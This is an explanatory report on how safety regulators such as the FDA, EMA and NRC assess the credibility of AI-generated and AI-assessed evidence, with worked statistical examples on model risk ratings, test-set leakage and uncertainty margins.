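# How safety regulators should weigh evidence that AI systems generated or assessed

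## AI evidence and the applicant who submits it

Safety regulators are public authorities that decide whether a company may sell a medicine, start up a reactor or put a new type of aircraft into service. In most of these fields, the regulator produces little of the evidence it relies on. The company asking for permission, called the applicant (drug regulators often say "sponsor"), runs and pays for the tests and submits the results, and the regulator's staff review them.

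In the United States, a company must test its drug in the laboratory and in animals, and then in people. It sends the data to the drug center of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists review them. According to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, the center "doesn't actually test drugs itself", though it does some limited research. It generally expects two well-designed clinical trials, so that its decision doesn't rest on chance or bias in a single trial, but one convincing trial may be enough if the disease is rare.

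More and more of what applicants submit has passed through artificial intelligence (AI), which in the FDA's usage means a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The drug center received over 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023, by the count in the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. Lee, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Methodological and regulatory considerations for causal AI in drug development*, put the total since 2016 at more than 800. If the two counts are comparable, something like 300 arrived after 2023, against 500 in the eight years before. (Under Executive Order 14434 the FDA (2026) now writes "super intelligence" for the same technology, so recent American documents may use either name.)

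Sometimes the applicant also built the AI that evaluated its product. A reviewer who sees only the results cannot tell how reliable that AI is.

### Generating, assessing and drafting

The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) agreed on common principles in January 2026. The EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) define AI by its use "to generate or analyse evidence". Generating evidence and analysing it go wrong in different ways.

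AI-generated evidence is data or predictions that an AI system produced. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a nonbinding draft guidance, describes a hypothetical Drug A that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, the company kept every participant in the hospital for 24 hours after the dose. It now proposes to use a model that predicts each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and would send low-risk participants home. The prediction can't be checked when it is made, because any reaction would come later. AI-generated evidence also includes simulated patients and synthetic data. The FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* describes synthetic data as artificial values that imitate real patient data without containing any real person's information.

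With AI-assessed evidence, the data are real and the AI measures, grades, classifies or reviews them. The same draft guidance gives the example of Drug B, an injectable sold in multidose vials, whose manufacturer wants an AI to judge the fill level of every vial from camera images. Anyone who doubts the AI can go back to the vial and measure the volume, and the manufacturer does this for a sample from each batch. An AI's scores for biopsy slides can be checked in the same way, as long as somebody keeps the slides.

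A third use is drafting, as when a company has a language model write or translate the leaflet that goes into a medicine's box. The EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) asks for close human supervision, because generative models are prone to "plausible but erroneous or incomplete output", and expects the company to check the text before submitting it to a regulator. The FDA's guidance does not cover the drafting of submissions, as long as the AI's work does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

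If an AI drafts the summary of a trial's side effects and decides which reports describe the same event, it has classified data. Its mistakes will change the count of side effects, whatever the applicant calls the task, so a regulator has to ask how the AI affected the numbers.

A reviewer can check an AI-written draft against the underlying tables, and an AI assessment against the slide or vial. A prediction can be checked only against outcomes that someone still has to collect, and the applicant often hoped to avoid that expense. For example, the FDA lists reducing the number of animal studies as one use of AI, but the fewer animals a company tests, the fewer results there are to compare with the model's.

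### How regulators describe an AI's errors

The builder of an AI model divides the example data into three sets. An algorithm uses the training data to build the model, including its internal weights. The builder uses the tuning data to compare a small number of trained candidates and choose among their designs and settings, and the test data to measure how well the finished model performs on examples that weren't used in training or tuning. Many machine-learning engineers call the tuning set "validation data". The FDA avoids this term because "validation" has a separate legal meaning in its rules, so the word is likely to confuse readers who move between engineering papers and regulatory files.

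The value of a test set depends on how independent it is of the data used to build the model. The FDA suggests drawing it from a different clinical trial or health care system, or from different batches of a product. The EMA adds that a builder whose model fails the test must use a completely new test set after improving the model. Even carefully separated data can overlap, because the same patient may appear in two databases and one company's study protocols tend to share features that a model can pick up. The EMA therefore wants models with a large effect on patients or on the regulator's decision to be tested on newly acquired data.

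A test also needs a source of right answers. The FDA's glossary calls this the reference standard, the best available method for establishing the true state of whatever the AI judges. Simple accuracy against that standard can mislead badly. The EMA points out that a model which always gives the same answer will be 99% accurate if 99% of the test cases happen to have that answer. Regulators therefore ask for separate figures. Take an AI that looks for unsafe products:

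- Sensitivity is the share of the truly unsafe products that the AI flags.
- Specificity is the share of the truly safe products that the AI leaves unflagged.
- A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from a sample by a method that, over many repeated samples, would capture the true value about 95% of the time.

The FDA wants confidence intervals with all performance estimates, since two identical estimates can differ widely in precision. An AI that catches 90 of 100 unsafe products and one that catches 9 of 10 both have a measured sensitivity of 90%, but the interval is about 83% to 94% for the first and about 60% to 98% for the second.

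### What "weighing" evidence means

Regulators speak of the weight of evidence, and the likelihood ratio measures it exactly. For a product's safety, this ratio is the probability of the evidence if the product is safe divided by its probability if the product is unsafe. The further the ratio is above one, the more strongly the evidence favors safety.

Say that 95% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones pass a certain test. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5. Bayes' rule then gives the effect on belief:

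odds of safety after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

If a regulator starts at even odds, 1 to 1, that a product is safe, a pass raises the odds to 9.5 to 1, a probability of 9.5 / 10.5, or about 90%. If only one in ten products in its class is safe, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the same pass raises them to 9.5 to 9, a probability of about 51%. A failed test has a ratio of 0.05 / 0.90, or 1/18, and would lower even odds to a probability of about 5%. An ordinary test that safe and unsafe products pass at the same rate has a ratio of 1, so however much it cost, its result leaves the odds unchanged.

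In the vocabulary of the previous paragraphs this test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and the ratio for a pass is specificity / (1 − sensitivity). (Medical statisticians usually put the condition they are looking for on top of the fraction, so they would report the reciprocal, about 0.105, for the same result.)

The pass rate for unsafe products matters far more than the pass rate for safe ones. If the true pass rate for safe products is 90% instead of 95%, the ratio falls from 9.5 to 9. If the true pass rate for unsafe products is 20% instead of 10%, the ratio halves, and a pass raises the probability that a product is safe from 50% to only about 83%. Applicants probably know the pass rate for unsafe products least well, because companies tend to drop dangerous candidates early and have few of them to test on. If the test set has ten unsafe products and one passes, the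 interval for the 10% figure runs from about 2% to 40%. With the pass rate for safe products held at 95%, a pass then raises a 50% probability of safety to somewhere between 70% and 98%. A test set with a hundred unsafe products, ten of which passed, would narrow this range to between 84% and 95%.

Lee and colleagues, a group from the FDA, Berkeley, Microsoft Research and Pfizer, describe how AI can raise the same figure without anyone noticing. Machine-learning methods are usually designed to predict well. When analysts plug them naively into an estimate of a drug's effect, the estimate is often biased and its stated uncertainty unreliable, even in large samples. The analysis then concludes too often that a useless drug works, which lets a bad product pass. Checking predictive accuracy on a test set would not reveal this error.

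The FDA describes its decisions as deliberative and acknowledges that its reviewers may disagree with one another, or the agency with the drug maker, over the same data. A drug reviewer would not multiply ratios for a whole application, but the ratio is still useful for showing how much weight a pass deserves. It depends on the whole procedure that led to the pass, including who picked the test cases and which runs reached the regulator. The ratio falls if the applicant tried several models and submitted the one that gave the best answer, so two identical printouts can deserve different weights.

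### Who built the AI

An applicant that builds its own model knows more about it than anyone else, including which data went into it, which versions failed, and what the company already suspected about the product. It controls the model and usually chooses the test data. It also gains the sale if the result is favorable, so it has a more direct interest in a particular result than any other builder.

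Vendors sell or license an AI to applicants. A vendor knows its model's internals but may know little about the product under review, and it decides when the model changes and how much to disclose. It has an incentive to help customers win approval, but also to keep regulators' trust, because a tool that regulators no longer trust is worth little to customers.

A public body, such as a government laboratory or a university that publishes a toxicity model, knows the model's method and data but seldom sees an applicant's confidential files. It controls the model's releases and documentation. It makes no sales from an approval, but its staff will want people to adopt the model and may be slow to admit its faults.

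The regulator can also build an AI, and only the regulator sees the confidential files of many competing companies. It would then control both the tool and the decision, and would mostly gain time. Regulators already use AI. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, describes Elsa, a language model that helps FDA staff write and summarize reports, and December 2025 plans to use AI agents in premarket reviews. Using a tool is different from building it, though, and an agency that buys its AI depends on what the vendor chooses to disclose.

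In practice, a model will often be partly the vendor's work and partly the applicant's. For example, an applicant may take a vendor's general-purpose model and train it further on its own trial data. In such cases, the FDA asks which dataset was used for the original training and how the applicant obtained the model. Some applicants may be unable to answer fully.

Current rules only partly consider who built the AI. The FDA's draft seven-step framework rates a model by its influence on the decision and by the consequences of a wrong decision, but not by who built it. The EMA holds the applicant responsible for every algorithm and dataset the applicant uses, whoever made them. But if a third party's AI has a high impact on patients or on the regulator's decision, the EMA expects the AI's maker to have disclosed the details of its development during qualification, a procedure in which the regulator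 decides whether a tool is fit for a stated use. If a model in a clinical trial has that kind of impact and has not been qualified, the EMA may ask for its full architecture, development logs and training data.

Who built the AI should probably affect how the regulator carries out the steps that show whether a favorable result would have appeared anyway: the records of where the result came from, the checks on a sample of the AI's outputs, and the attempt by outsiders to obtain the result again. The rating of harm probably should not depend on who built the AI, because a participant whom the Drug A model wrongly sends home is in the same danger whoever wrote the code.

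## Rating how much a decision depends on a model

Drug regulators took their method of rating a model's potential for harm from mechanical engineering. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for deciding how far to trust a computer simulation of a medical device. "V&V" stands for verification and validation, which check the code and the accuracy of the results. ASME wrote the standard for physics-based models, such as a calculation of the stresses in the frame of an artificial heart valve. Engineers who follow it assess how much a decision will depend on the simulation and how much harm a wrong decision could do, then match the rigor of their testing to both.

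The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 applies the same reasoning to AI. The agency credits V&V 40 for three of the guidance's concepts: the question of interest (the decision the model helps to make), the context of use (the model's exact role in answering that question, alongside any other evidence the applicant has) and model risk. It doesn't credit V&V 40 for the guidance's advice on testing AI, and there was good reason to borrow only the concepts used to rate models. A wrong answer does the same harm whether equations or training data produced it. But an engineer can check a stress calculation against the laws of mechanics, while there are no such laws for checking a model trained on patient records, and that model's performance can change when incoming data differ from its training data.

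The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and drug-industry associations write common guidelines, also drew on V&V 40 for its guideline M15. M15 covers model-informed drug development, the use of modeling and simulation to generate evidence about a drug, and lists AI among the methods. The regulators in ICH adopted it on 29 January 2026, according to the EMA's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026), and it took effect in the European Union on 23 July. The FDA published the American version, *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), as final guidance on 3 June. Like other FDA guidance, it is nonbinding.

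The FDA's AI guidance has moved more slowly. It was still listed as a draft in the middle of 2026, and there is no sign of a final version since. The agency's drug center, CDER, has put AI on its list of guidance planned for 2026, according to RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*, but that item may not be this draft. Bilodeau reports that the commissioner, Marty Makary, who had pushed for AI across the agency, has left, and so has its chief AI officer. She quotes Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as the drug center's contact, as saying "It's unclear now what the leadership and governance structure are". The FDA (2026) now uses the term "super intelligence" instead of "AI", and a final version would probably do the same.

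M15 has settled the ratings, but the FDA's fuller advice on AI is still a draft, marked "Not for Implementation" on every page. M15 can't simply replace that draft, because M15 is about model-informed drug development, while the draft also covers manufacturing and the handling of side-effect reports after approval. A camera that inspects vials in a factory, for example, hardly counts as model-informed drug development.

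### The FDA's seven steps

In step 1, the applicant states the question of interest. For Drug A, the medicine with a life-threatening reaction, the question is which trial participants are at low risk and don't need to stay in the hospital after the dose. For Drug B, the injectable in multidose vials, the question is whether the vials meet the specification for fill volume.

Step 2 defines the context of use. Drug A's model alone determines who goes home, whereas Drug B's AI is used alongside staff measurements of a sample from each batch.

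In step 3, the applicant rates the model risk by combining two ratings, model influence and the consequence of a wrong decision. Model influence is the weight of the AI's output relative to the other evidence. The consequence rating covers how bad the outcome would be and how probable it is. The FDA wants applicants to rate the consequence from the question of interest alone, so giving the model a smaller part lowers the influence rating but not the consequence rating.

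For Drug A, influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is high. The AI's output alone determines who goes home, and a participant sent home by mistake could have a life-threatening reaction somewhere without proper treatment.

For Drug B, the consequence is also high. If a vial holds too little, a nurse may be unable to draw up the labeled amount or may pool several vials for one dose, and either can lead to a medication error. But the company also has evidence from measured samples, so the FDA rates the model's influence as low, which combined with the high consequence makes the model risk medium.

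If Drug B's manufacturer stopped measuring samples, the model's influence would rise to high and the model risk would also rise, even though the AI had not changed. This could easily happen, because a factory may run the same system for years and sampling costs money. The FDA asks manufacturers to monitor such models throughout the product's life and to repeat parts of the assessment after significant changes to the model. They should probably also repeat step 3 when the other evidence changes.

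In step 4, the applicant plans how to establish the model's credibility, meaning trust in its performance for this one context of use. The plan describes the model's inputs, outputs and architecture, the data behind it, and how the applicant trained it and will test it. Depending on the rating from step 3, the FDA may request anything from minimal information, for some low-risk models, to everything on its list and more, for high-risk ones. Applicants should also set stricter performance targets for high-risk models. The FDA strongly encourages applicants to discuss the plan with it first, bringing at least the results of the first three steps and a proposal for the tests.

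In step 5 the applicant carries out the plan, and in step 6 it writes a report on the results, including any departures from the plan. The applicant may include the report in its application, or keep it and show it to the FDA on request, for example at an inspection. Companies already keep much of their post-approval paperwork on side effects this way, so a reviewer may never read the report on an AI that sorts side-effect cases.

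Step 7 is the judgment whether the model is adequate for its context of use. The FDA's two examples stop at step 3, since the right tests depend on the details of each development program. If either the applicant or the FDA finds that the model's credibility falls short of what its risk requires, the draft allows five outcomes:

1. The applicant adds other kinds of evidence, which lowers the model's influence. Drug A's company might have a physician examine each participant before discharge.
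2. The applicant tests the model more rigorously or adds more development data.
3. The applicant introduces controls that reduce the risk. Participants who go home might wear a monitor and stay within a few minutes of a hospital.
4. The applicant changes the modeling approach.
5. The applicant or the FDA finds the model's output inadequate, and they reject or revise the context of use. Drug A's company might use the model only to pick participants who need more than the usual 24 hours in the hospital.

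Adding evidence or controls does not change the model. An applicant can therefore get a mediocre model through step 7 by reducing how much the decision depends on it, which is reasonable as long as the reduction is real.

### What M15 and the European documents add

M15 has nearly the same ratings as the FDA's draft, each on a scale of low, medium and high. The main addition is that the applicant must justify every rating in writing, which gives a reviewer who disagrees an argument to respond to. For example, if the applicant writes that "the influence is low because three completed trials point the same way", the reviewer can ask to see the trials.

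M15 and the FDA's draft may give different results for cases like Drug B. According to the EMA's text of M15, model risk is low if the influence and consequence ratings are both low, and high if both are high. If they differ, the more important one may determine the result, even if it is the lower rating, and the applicant explains why. A model with low influence and high consequence ratings could therefore be rated high risk under M15 but medium risk under the FDA's draft.

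M15 also includes a rating called model impact, which has no counterpart in the FDA's draft. It measures how far the applicant's approach departs from regulatory standards or, where no standard exists, from what regulators would expect. For example, a company departs very little if it uses a simulation to choose the doses for the usual dose-finding trial, but a long way if it submits the simulation in place of the trial. Model impact can be high even if model risk is low, as when a company answers a minor question in a completely new way. A high rating means that regulators have little experience to go on and should look at the proposal early. Drug A's model would probably rate high on model impact too, since all participants in the earlier trials stayed in the hospital.

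The ratings go into an assessment table, with a separate table for each question of interest. The applicant fills it in at the planning stage, generally before the model has produced any relevant results, and again at submission. The table also lists the technical criteria by which the applicant will judge the model and explains why they are strict enough for the model's risk. Setting the criteria in advance makes it harder to loosen them after a disappointing result, because the regulator can compare the final table with the earlier one. ICH encourages early agreement to make later acceptance easier, but doesn't require it. A company that skips the early meeting could therefore submit a table with criteria chosen to fit its results.

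The EMA's 2024 reflection paper on AI places heavier demands on AI that has a high impact on either patients or the regulator's decision. These categories roughly correspond to the consequence of a wrong decision and to model influence, but the EMA doesn't combine them in a matrix or a single grade, so it has no rule that lets a low rating on one offset a high rating on the other. The EMA also goes further than the FDA's draft in tying specific demands to a category, such as newly acquired test data or access to development logs. The FDA's draft mostly leaves what a high rating requires to discussion between the applicant and the agency.

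In January 2026 the two agencies jointly published ten principles, which include a risk-based approach and a clear context of use but no rating scale or examples. The FDA says companies "can consider" them. Both agencies have thus endorsed rating risk without promising to give the same model the same rating. M15 comes closer to such a promise, at least for the models it covers.

### How far to trust the ratings

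The applicant proposes the ratings, and it gains from low ones because they mean less testing and less disclosure. The FDA describes the rating as a joint judgment and offers feedback, so it can object. But the applicant also writes the question of interest, and the consequence rating depends on how that question is worded. Drug A's company could ask "Which participants would benefit from extended observation?" instead of "Which participants do not need inpatient monitoring?" The same people would go home, but an error would sound like a missed benefit. A regulator can guard against this by rating what would happen to a patient if the model were wrong.

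Influence is easier to talk down, because the rating depends on whether other evidence exists more than on what this evidence could reveal. Drug B's influence is low because staff measure a sample from each batch, but the FDA gives no sample size. Suppose they measure 20 vials, and 1% of the vials that the AI has passed are underfilled. If the measurements are exact, the chance that the sample includes at least one underfilled vial is

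1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18

and about four out of five such batches would leave the factory with the fault unnoticed. A sample of 300 vials would reveal it 95% of the time. If the AI had failed so badly that 20% of the vials were underfilled, even a sample of 20 would reveal it 99% of the time.

The likelihood ratio supports the same conclusion. A sound batch always yields a clean sample, while a batch with 1% underfilled vials yields a clean sample of 20 with a probability of 0.82. The ratio is 1 / 0.82, or about 1.2, so a clean sample of 20 is almost no evidence that the batch is sound. For a clean sample of 300, the ratio is about 20. A sample of 20 vials thus justifies a low influence rating for gross failures of the AI, but for a small, steady error the AI is practically the only check, and its influence is high. An applicant that claims low influence should therefore say how large an error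 the other evidence would catch, preferably in M15's written justification.

Human review raises the same difficulty. If a physician must confirm each of the Drug A model's decisions, the company can argue that the AI is no longer the sole judge. That depends on how often the physician notices a wrong answer, which nobody has measured at step 3. In step 4, the FDA asks that tests of a model with a "human in the loop" cover the performance of the person and the AI together, but by then a lower influence rating may have reduced the amount of testing. It would be safer to rate the model's influence as if the physician always agreed with it, and to lower the rating once a test has shown otherwise.

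A scale of low, medium and high puts ratings in order but doesn't show how far apart they are, so it can't be used to set how accurate a model has to be. Suppose a regulator would accept one missed reaction per 1,000 participants in the Drug A trial. If 5 of the 1,000 would have the reaction, the model needs to catch 4 of them, a sensitivity of 80%. If 50 would have it, the model needs to catch 49, a sensitivity of 98%. The consequence rating is supposed to account for the probability of harm, but with only three grades and a life-threatening reaction, both versions of the trial would probably be rated high. Two models with the same rating may therefore need very different performance targets, which the applicant and the regulator still have to work out from the actual numbers.

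Combining the ratings loses more information. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) object to a single averaged risk score because strong evidence on one point can conceal a serious weakness on another. They also want assessors to judge how well the evidence supports a claim separately from what happens if an institution relies on that claim. They write about AI that makes claims about people, for instance in hiring, and not about medicines.

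The FDA's draft mostly respects this distinction, since it rates the stakes in step 3 and examines the evidence in steps 4 to 7. The objection applies more strongly to the matrix itself. Drug B was graded "medium" for low influence and high consequence, and a model with middling ratings on both would presumably get the same grade. Errors by that model might cause moderate harm fairly often. With Drug B, few errors would get past the samples if they are large enough, but one that did could cause serious harm. The priority for Drug B is therefore to protect the sampling, while the other model most needs better accuracy.

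It seems better to keep the combined grade as a rough guide to how much documentation to ask for, and to use the separate ratings, which M15's table already shows, to set performance targets and choose controls. Letting the worse rating decide the grade would make Drug B's model risk high, but it would do the same for nearly every model used for a question of drug safety, because wrong answers to such questions tend to have serious consequences. The FDA would then lose its grounds for asking less of a camera backed by measurements than of a model that sends people home on its own.

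Mukundan and colleagues propose a "validity case" instead of a score. This is a reasoned account of the evidence for each claim on which a decision rests. In their example, an employer uses a model to predict how long applicants will stay in a job, reads a low forecast as a lack of diligence, and rejects the applicant. Even if the forecast is accurate, the employer needs evidence that it reflects diligence, and further evidence that rejecting such people improves recruitment.

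The question of interest for Drug A, which participants "can be considered low risk and do not need inpatient monitoring", similarly combines two claims. Testing the model's predictions helps show whether a participant is at low risk. Whether that participant can safely go home also depends on how fast the reaction develops, how far away the hospital is, and how well doctors can treat a late arrival. Even a perfectly accurate prediction of a 2% risk would not provide that information. A careful reviewer following the FDA's seven steps could raise these points when discussing the context of use, but the ratings would not prompt the reviewer to do so. A validity case would list them as separate claims, each with its own evidence.

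The validity case takes longer to write and read than a grade, and nobody has yet tested whether different assessors would reach consistent conclusions with it. For a low-risk model, the three-grade scale is probably good enough. For a model like Drug A's, where one wrong answer could kill someone, a few extra pages of argument are little work compared with the trial.

The FDA's draft excludes drug discovery from rating, along with drafting and other operational uses that don't affect safety, quality or study results. Deciding whether an operational use could have such an effect is already a small risk assessment. The applicant makes it alone and need not write it down, though the FDA encourages companies that are unsure to ask. If each application briefly stated where the company used AI for drafting and why it believes the results were unaffected, a reviewer could question that judgment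 with little extra work for either side.

Neither M15 nor the FDA's draft includes a rating for who built the model. The usual defense is that risk comes from how a model is used, not from who built it, and both documents treat model risk as specific to a question of interest rather than intrinsic to the model. On this view, anyone who doubts the builder should examine the test results more closely instead of rating the stakes higher than they are.

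This seems right as an account of what the rating means. But the FDA scales nearly everything else to the rating, including the level of oversight, the strictness of the performance targets and the detail of the documentation, so anything the rating leaves out can easily be missing from what the FDA asks for. Suppose one company licenses a model for Drug A and has an outside laboratory test it, while another builds and tests the model itself. Both models are high-risk, so under its scale the FDA asks the same of both companies, although the one that did everything itself had far more opportunity to steer the result.

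Mukundan and colleagues would call for independent assessment if the consequences are severe, the assumptions are contested, or an institution's incentives threaten a credible review. The FDA could add a similar condition to step 4. An applicant that built its own AI would still get the same model-risk rating as other applicants, but someone outside the company would have to run or repeat some of the tests.

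## Testing a computational model for one stated use

Someone has to decide which tests matter before an outsider can run or repeat a model's tests. Regulators of medicines, reactors and automated cars ask for broadly the same ones. Verification checks that the code and calculations work as intended, and validation compares the results with what really happened. The applicant then estimates how far off the results could be, and shows that the test cases resemble the situations where it will use the model.

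M15 sets out these tests for medicines in about two pages, which ICH kept general so that they would suit any modeling method. Medical devices have a separate final guidance, the FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). It follows V&V 40 closely and covers models built from physical or biological laws. In a presentation of the guidance, FDA scientist Pathmanathan (2024) lists standalone machine-learning models as out of scope. If a simulation combines physics with a learned component, the guidance applies only to the physics-based part.

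### The tests in order

Verification comes first because a coding error can spoil every later result. Under M15, the applicant checks the code it wrote, the equations and the calculations, and keeps the records for the regulator. Suppose the model for Drug A, the FDA's hypothetical medicine with a life-threatening reaction, uses creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. American laboratories report creatinine in milligrams per deciliter, and many others use micromoles per liter, which gives a number 88 times as large. A program that failed to convert between the two would give the model wrong values for some participants. Verification should catch this error before anyone assesses the model's accuracy.

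A physics-based simulation also needs to be checked for numerical error. To calculate the stress in a heart valve's frame, an engineer divides the frame into small elements and solves the equations for each. If halving their size changes the calculated stress a lot, the elements are too large.

Validation needs a question about the real world that a test can answer. Pathmanathan rejects "Is the device safe?" as too broad, but accepts a question such as whether the device resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected radial load. The applicant then defines a scale of rigor for each aspect of the test and chooses a level that matches the model risk. For the number of devices tested on the bench, the scale might run from one to several to enough for a statistical conclusion.

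The device guidance also allows applicants to support a simulation with weaker evidence, such as its fit to its calibration data or the plausibility of its assumptions. This is defensible for a physics-based model, because the laws of mechanics limit what it can fit. A flexible learned model can fit its training data almost perfectly and still fail on new patients, so a good fit is almost no evidence that it works. M15 names this problem, overfitting, as the typical one for AI. The EMA's text of M15 encourages validation with independent data and calls it essential in some cases. It should be essential for every high-risk learned model.

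Applicants can measure uncertainty by varying the model's assumptions and inputs to see how much the results change, which is called a sensitivity analysis. They can also calculate a confidence interval for the model's measured performance.

Applicability is the test most closely tied to the context of use. A model that predicts reactions to Drug A well in healthy 30-year-olds may not apply to a new trial that enrolls 70-year-olds with kidney disease. M15 therefore treats validation as an overall comparison with data and existing knowledge, while applicability is assessed separately for each intended use.

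A model can need much stronger evidence for one use than for another, even when the patients are the same. *Regulatory Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence Models to Reduce Sample Sizes* (2026) applies the FDA's draft framework to trials in which an AI predicts each participant's outcome. Statisticians adjust for the predictions when they compare the treatment groups, which removes some of the noise, so a smaller trial may be enough. If the predictions are poor, randomization still protects the comparison, and the main danger is that the trial will be too small to detect the drug's effect. Equally poor predictions could lead to deaths if a company used them to decide which patients leave the hospital.

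### A worked example: who may go home

Suppose Drug A's new trial has 1,000 participants, 50 of whom will have the reaction. If the AI has a sensitivity of 90%, it keeps 45 of those 50 in the hospital. If its specificity is 80%, it sends home 760 of the 950 who will not have the reaction.

| | Will have the reaction | Will not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent home | 5 | 760 | 765 |
| Kept in the hospital | 45 | 190 | 235 |
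| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The AI sends 765 people home, including 5 who are not safe. That is 1 in 153, compared with 1 in 20 among all participants. A "low risk" result has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.10 = 8, so it raises the odds that a participant is safe from 19:1 to 152:1.

Simple accuracy would mislead here too. Sending everyone home would be right for 95% of the participants, compared with 80.5% for the AI, but it would put all 50 in danger. Under M15, applicants should give priority to the measures that relate to the question of interest, which here is the number of people wrongly sent home.

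That number is uncertain. If the 90% comes from a test set in which the AI caught 45 of 50 reactions, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 78% to 97%. The AI could therefore miss about 2 to 11 of every 50 reactions. Adding participants who never had the reaction to the test set would not narrow this range, because sensitivity is measured only in people who had it.

The stricter limit of one miss per 1,000 participants requires a sensitivity of 98%. For the lower end of the interval to reach 98%, the AI would have to catch 183 reactions out of 183. At 50 reactions per 1,000 participants, the company would need test data from about 3,660 people, all of whom had stayed in the hospital. The company could make the AI more cautious, so that it kept more people in the hospital, but it would still need these cases to prove that the change worked.

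The calculation also assumes that doctors correctly recognized every reaction in the test data, although reference tests also have errors. A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the test set is unlike the new trial, or if the AI was trained on some of it, the true sensitivity may lie well outside the interval.

### Why learned models need more testing

*Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (2025) points out that a learned model has no physical laws behind it because it is derived from experimental data. Verification can show that the training program ran correctly, but most of the evidence for the model has to come from testing it on new data.

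Those data must not overlap with the training data. Suppose that 20 of the 50 people with reactions in Drug A's test set had also taken part, under different participant numbers, in an earlier study that supplied training data. The AI identifies all 20, because it has in effect memorized them, and 25 of the other 30. The company reports 45 out of 50, or 90%, but the figure for people who were not in the training data is 25 out of 30, or 83%. At that rate, the AI would miss about 8 participants in the new trial, rather than the 5 implied by the company's figure.

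Machine-learning engineers call this leakage, and it can happen without duplicate patients. If nurses ordered a certain blood test only when they noticed early signs of a reaction, the presence of a result alone would reveal the outcome. The AI would appear to perform very well on the old records but lose that clue in the new trial, where it has to decide before any signs appear. The FDA's draft asks applicants to explain and justify any overlap between development and test data, but they can only explain overlap they know about. A reviewer should probably ask how the company searched for overlap and when each input became available.

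Data drift, a difference between the data a model is used on and the data it learned from, can make the results of even a sound test unreliable. If the new trial used a higher dose and 100 of 1,000 participants had the reaction, a model whose sensitivity stayed at 90% would miss 10 of them. Its sensitivity could easily fall as well, since people who tolerated the old dose may react to the new one. A physics-based model can also be wrong outside the range in which it was tested, but its equations give engineers some basis for judging how far to extend it.

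The model may also change. The FDA notes that some AI models adapt without human intervention, and a vendor that runs a model on its own servers can replace it under the same name. The applicant's test results would then describe a model no longer in use. The FDA wants applicants to describe how they tracked software versions. Manufacturers' monitoring plans should also state what would trigger a retest. An additional safeguard that takes little effort is to rerun a fixed set of inputs before each use and compare the outputs with stored ones to detect changes.

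That safeguard works less well for generative models, such as language models, which usually pick each word partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. Say that a language model reads each Drug A participant's records and has a 90% chance of recognizing a person who will have the reaction. If staff may run it three times and accept any "low risk" answer, and the runs err independently, the chance of a miss rises from 10% to

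1 − 0.9^3 ≈ 27%

or about 14 people out of the 50. The number of runs and the rule for combining them are therefore part of the model, and the company has to fix both before the test. The FDA suggests studies of repeatability to measure this kind of variation. An applicant can often reduce it by making the model always choose the likeliest word, but a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is no safer.

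### The nuclear regulator's process

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long experience with models that nobody can fully test in real use. A company that wants to run a reactor has to show what would happen if, for example, a large cooling pipe broke, and it can't test this by breaking a pipe in a working plant. Regulatory Guide 1.203 describes a process the NRC accepts for developing and testing the computer codes that simulate such accidents. The NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005) contains the instructions for its reviewers.

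Experts first list the physical phenomena that occur in the accident and rank them by their effect on the result, such as the peak temperature of the cladding (the metal tubes that hold the fuel). The code must model the important phenomena accurately but may treat minor ones more roughly. Because the early rankings rely heavily on opinion, reviewers expect the company to revise them as results come in from experiments and calculations.

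The company then compares the code with two kinds of experiment. Separate effects tests isolate one phenomenon, such as heat passing from a hot surface to steam. Integral effects tests, usually run in a facility smaller than a real plant, show whether the code predicts the phenomena correctly when they interact. Only the second kind of test is available for a learned model like Drug A's, because its internal steps generally don't correspond to anything a doctor could measure separately.

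This matters because a code can reach the right answer through errors that cancel out. The NRC cites a calculation that predicted the peak cladding temperature well while water was refilling the core, although it got the proportion of steam in the core wrong. Reviewers therefore compare the code with all the important measurements, not just the final result. Drug A's model might similarly do well because it has learned which hospitals reported the most reactions, but there would be no intermediate measurement, like the proportion of steam, to reveal this. Engineers can try to explain a learned model's predictions, but the 2025 paper on nuclear machine learning warns that this often means building a second model to explain the first. Testing Drug A's model at hospitals that contributed no training data would be a more direct check.

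Engineers use a scaling analysis to assess whether results from a test facility apply to the plant. They describe both with dimensionless numbers, which are ratios of quantities such as the forces in a flow and can be equal in systems of very different size. Where the numbers differ, the company has to account for the distortion in its uncertainty estimate. Medicine has no equivalent ratios for judging whether results from 30-year-olds will hold for 70-year-olds, so the only safe course is to test the model on 70-year-olds.

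The NRC then checks the uncertainty against the design margin. In a licensing calculation, the combined uncertainty of the code and its application must be smaller than that margin. US rules have long capped the peak cladding temperature at 2,200°F, so a predicted peak of 2,000°F would leave a margin of 200°F, and an uncertainty of 250°F would be too large. Drug regulators could apply the same rule. If they would tolerate 8 misses in the Drug A trial, the estimate of 5 would leave a margin of 3. The upper end of the range is 11, which is 6 above the estimate, so the model would fail.

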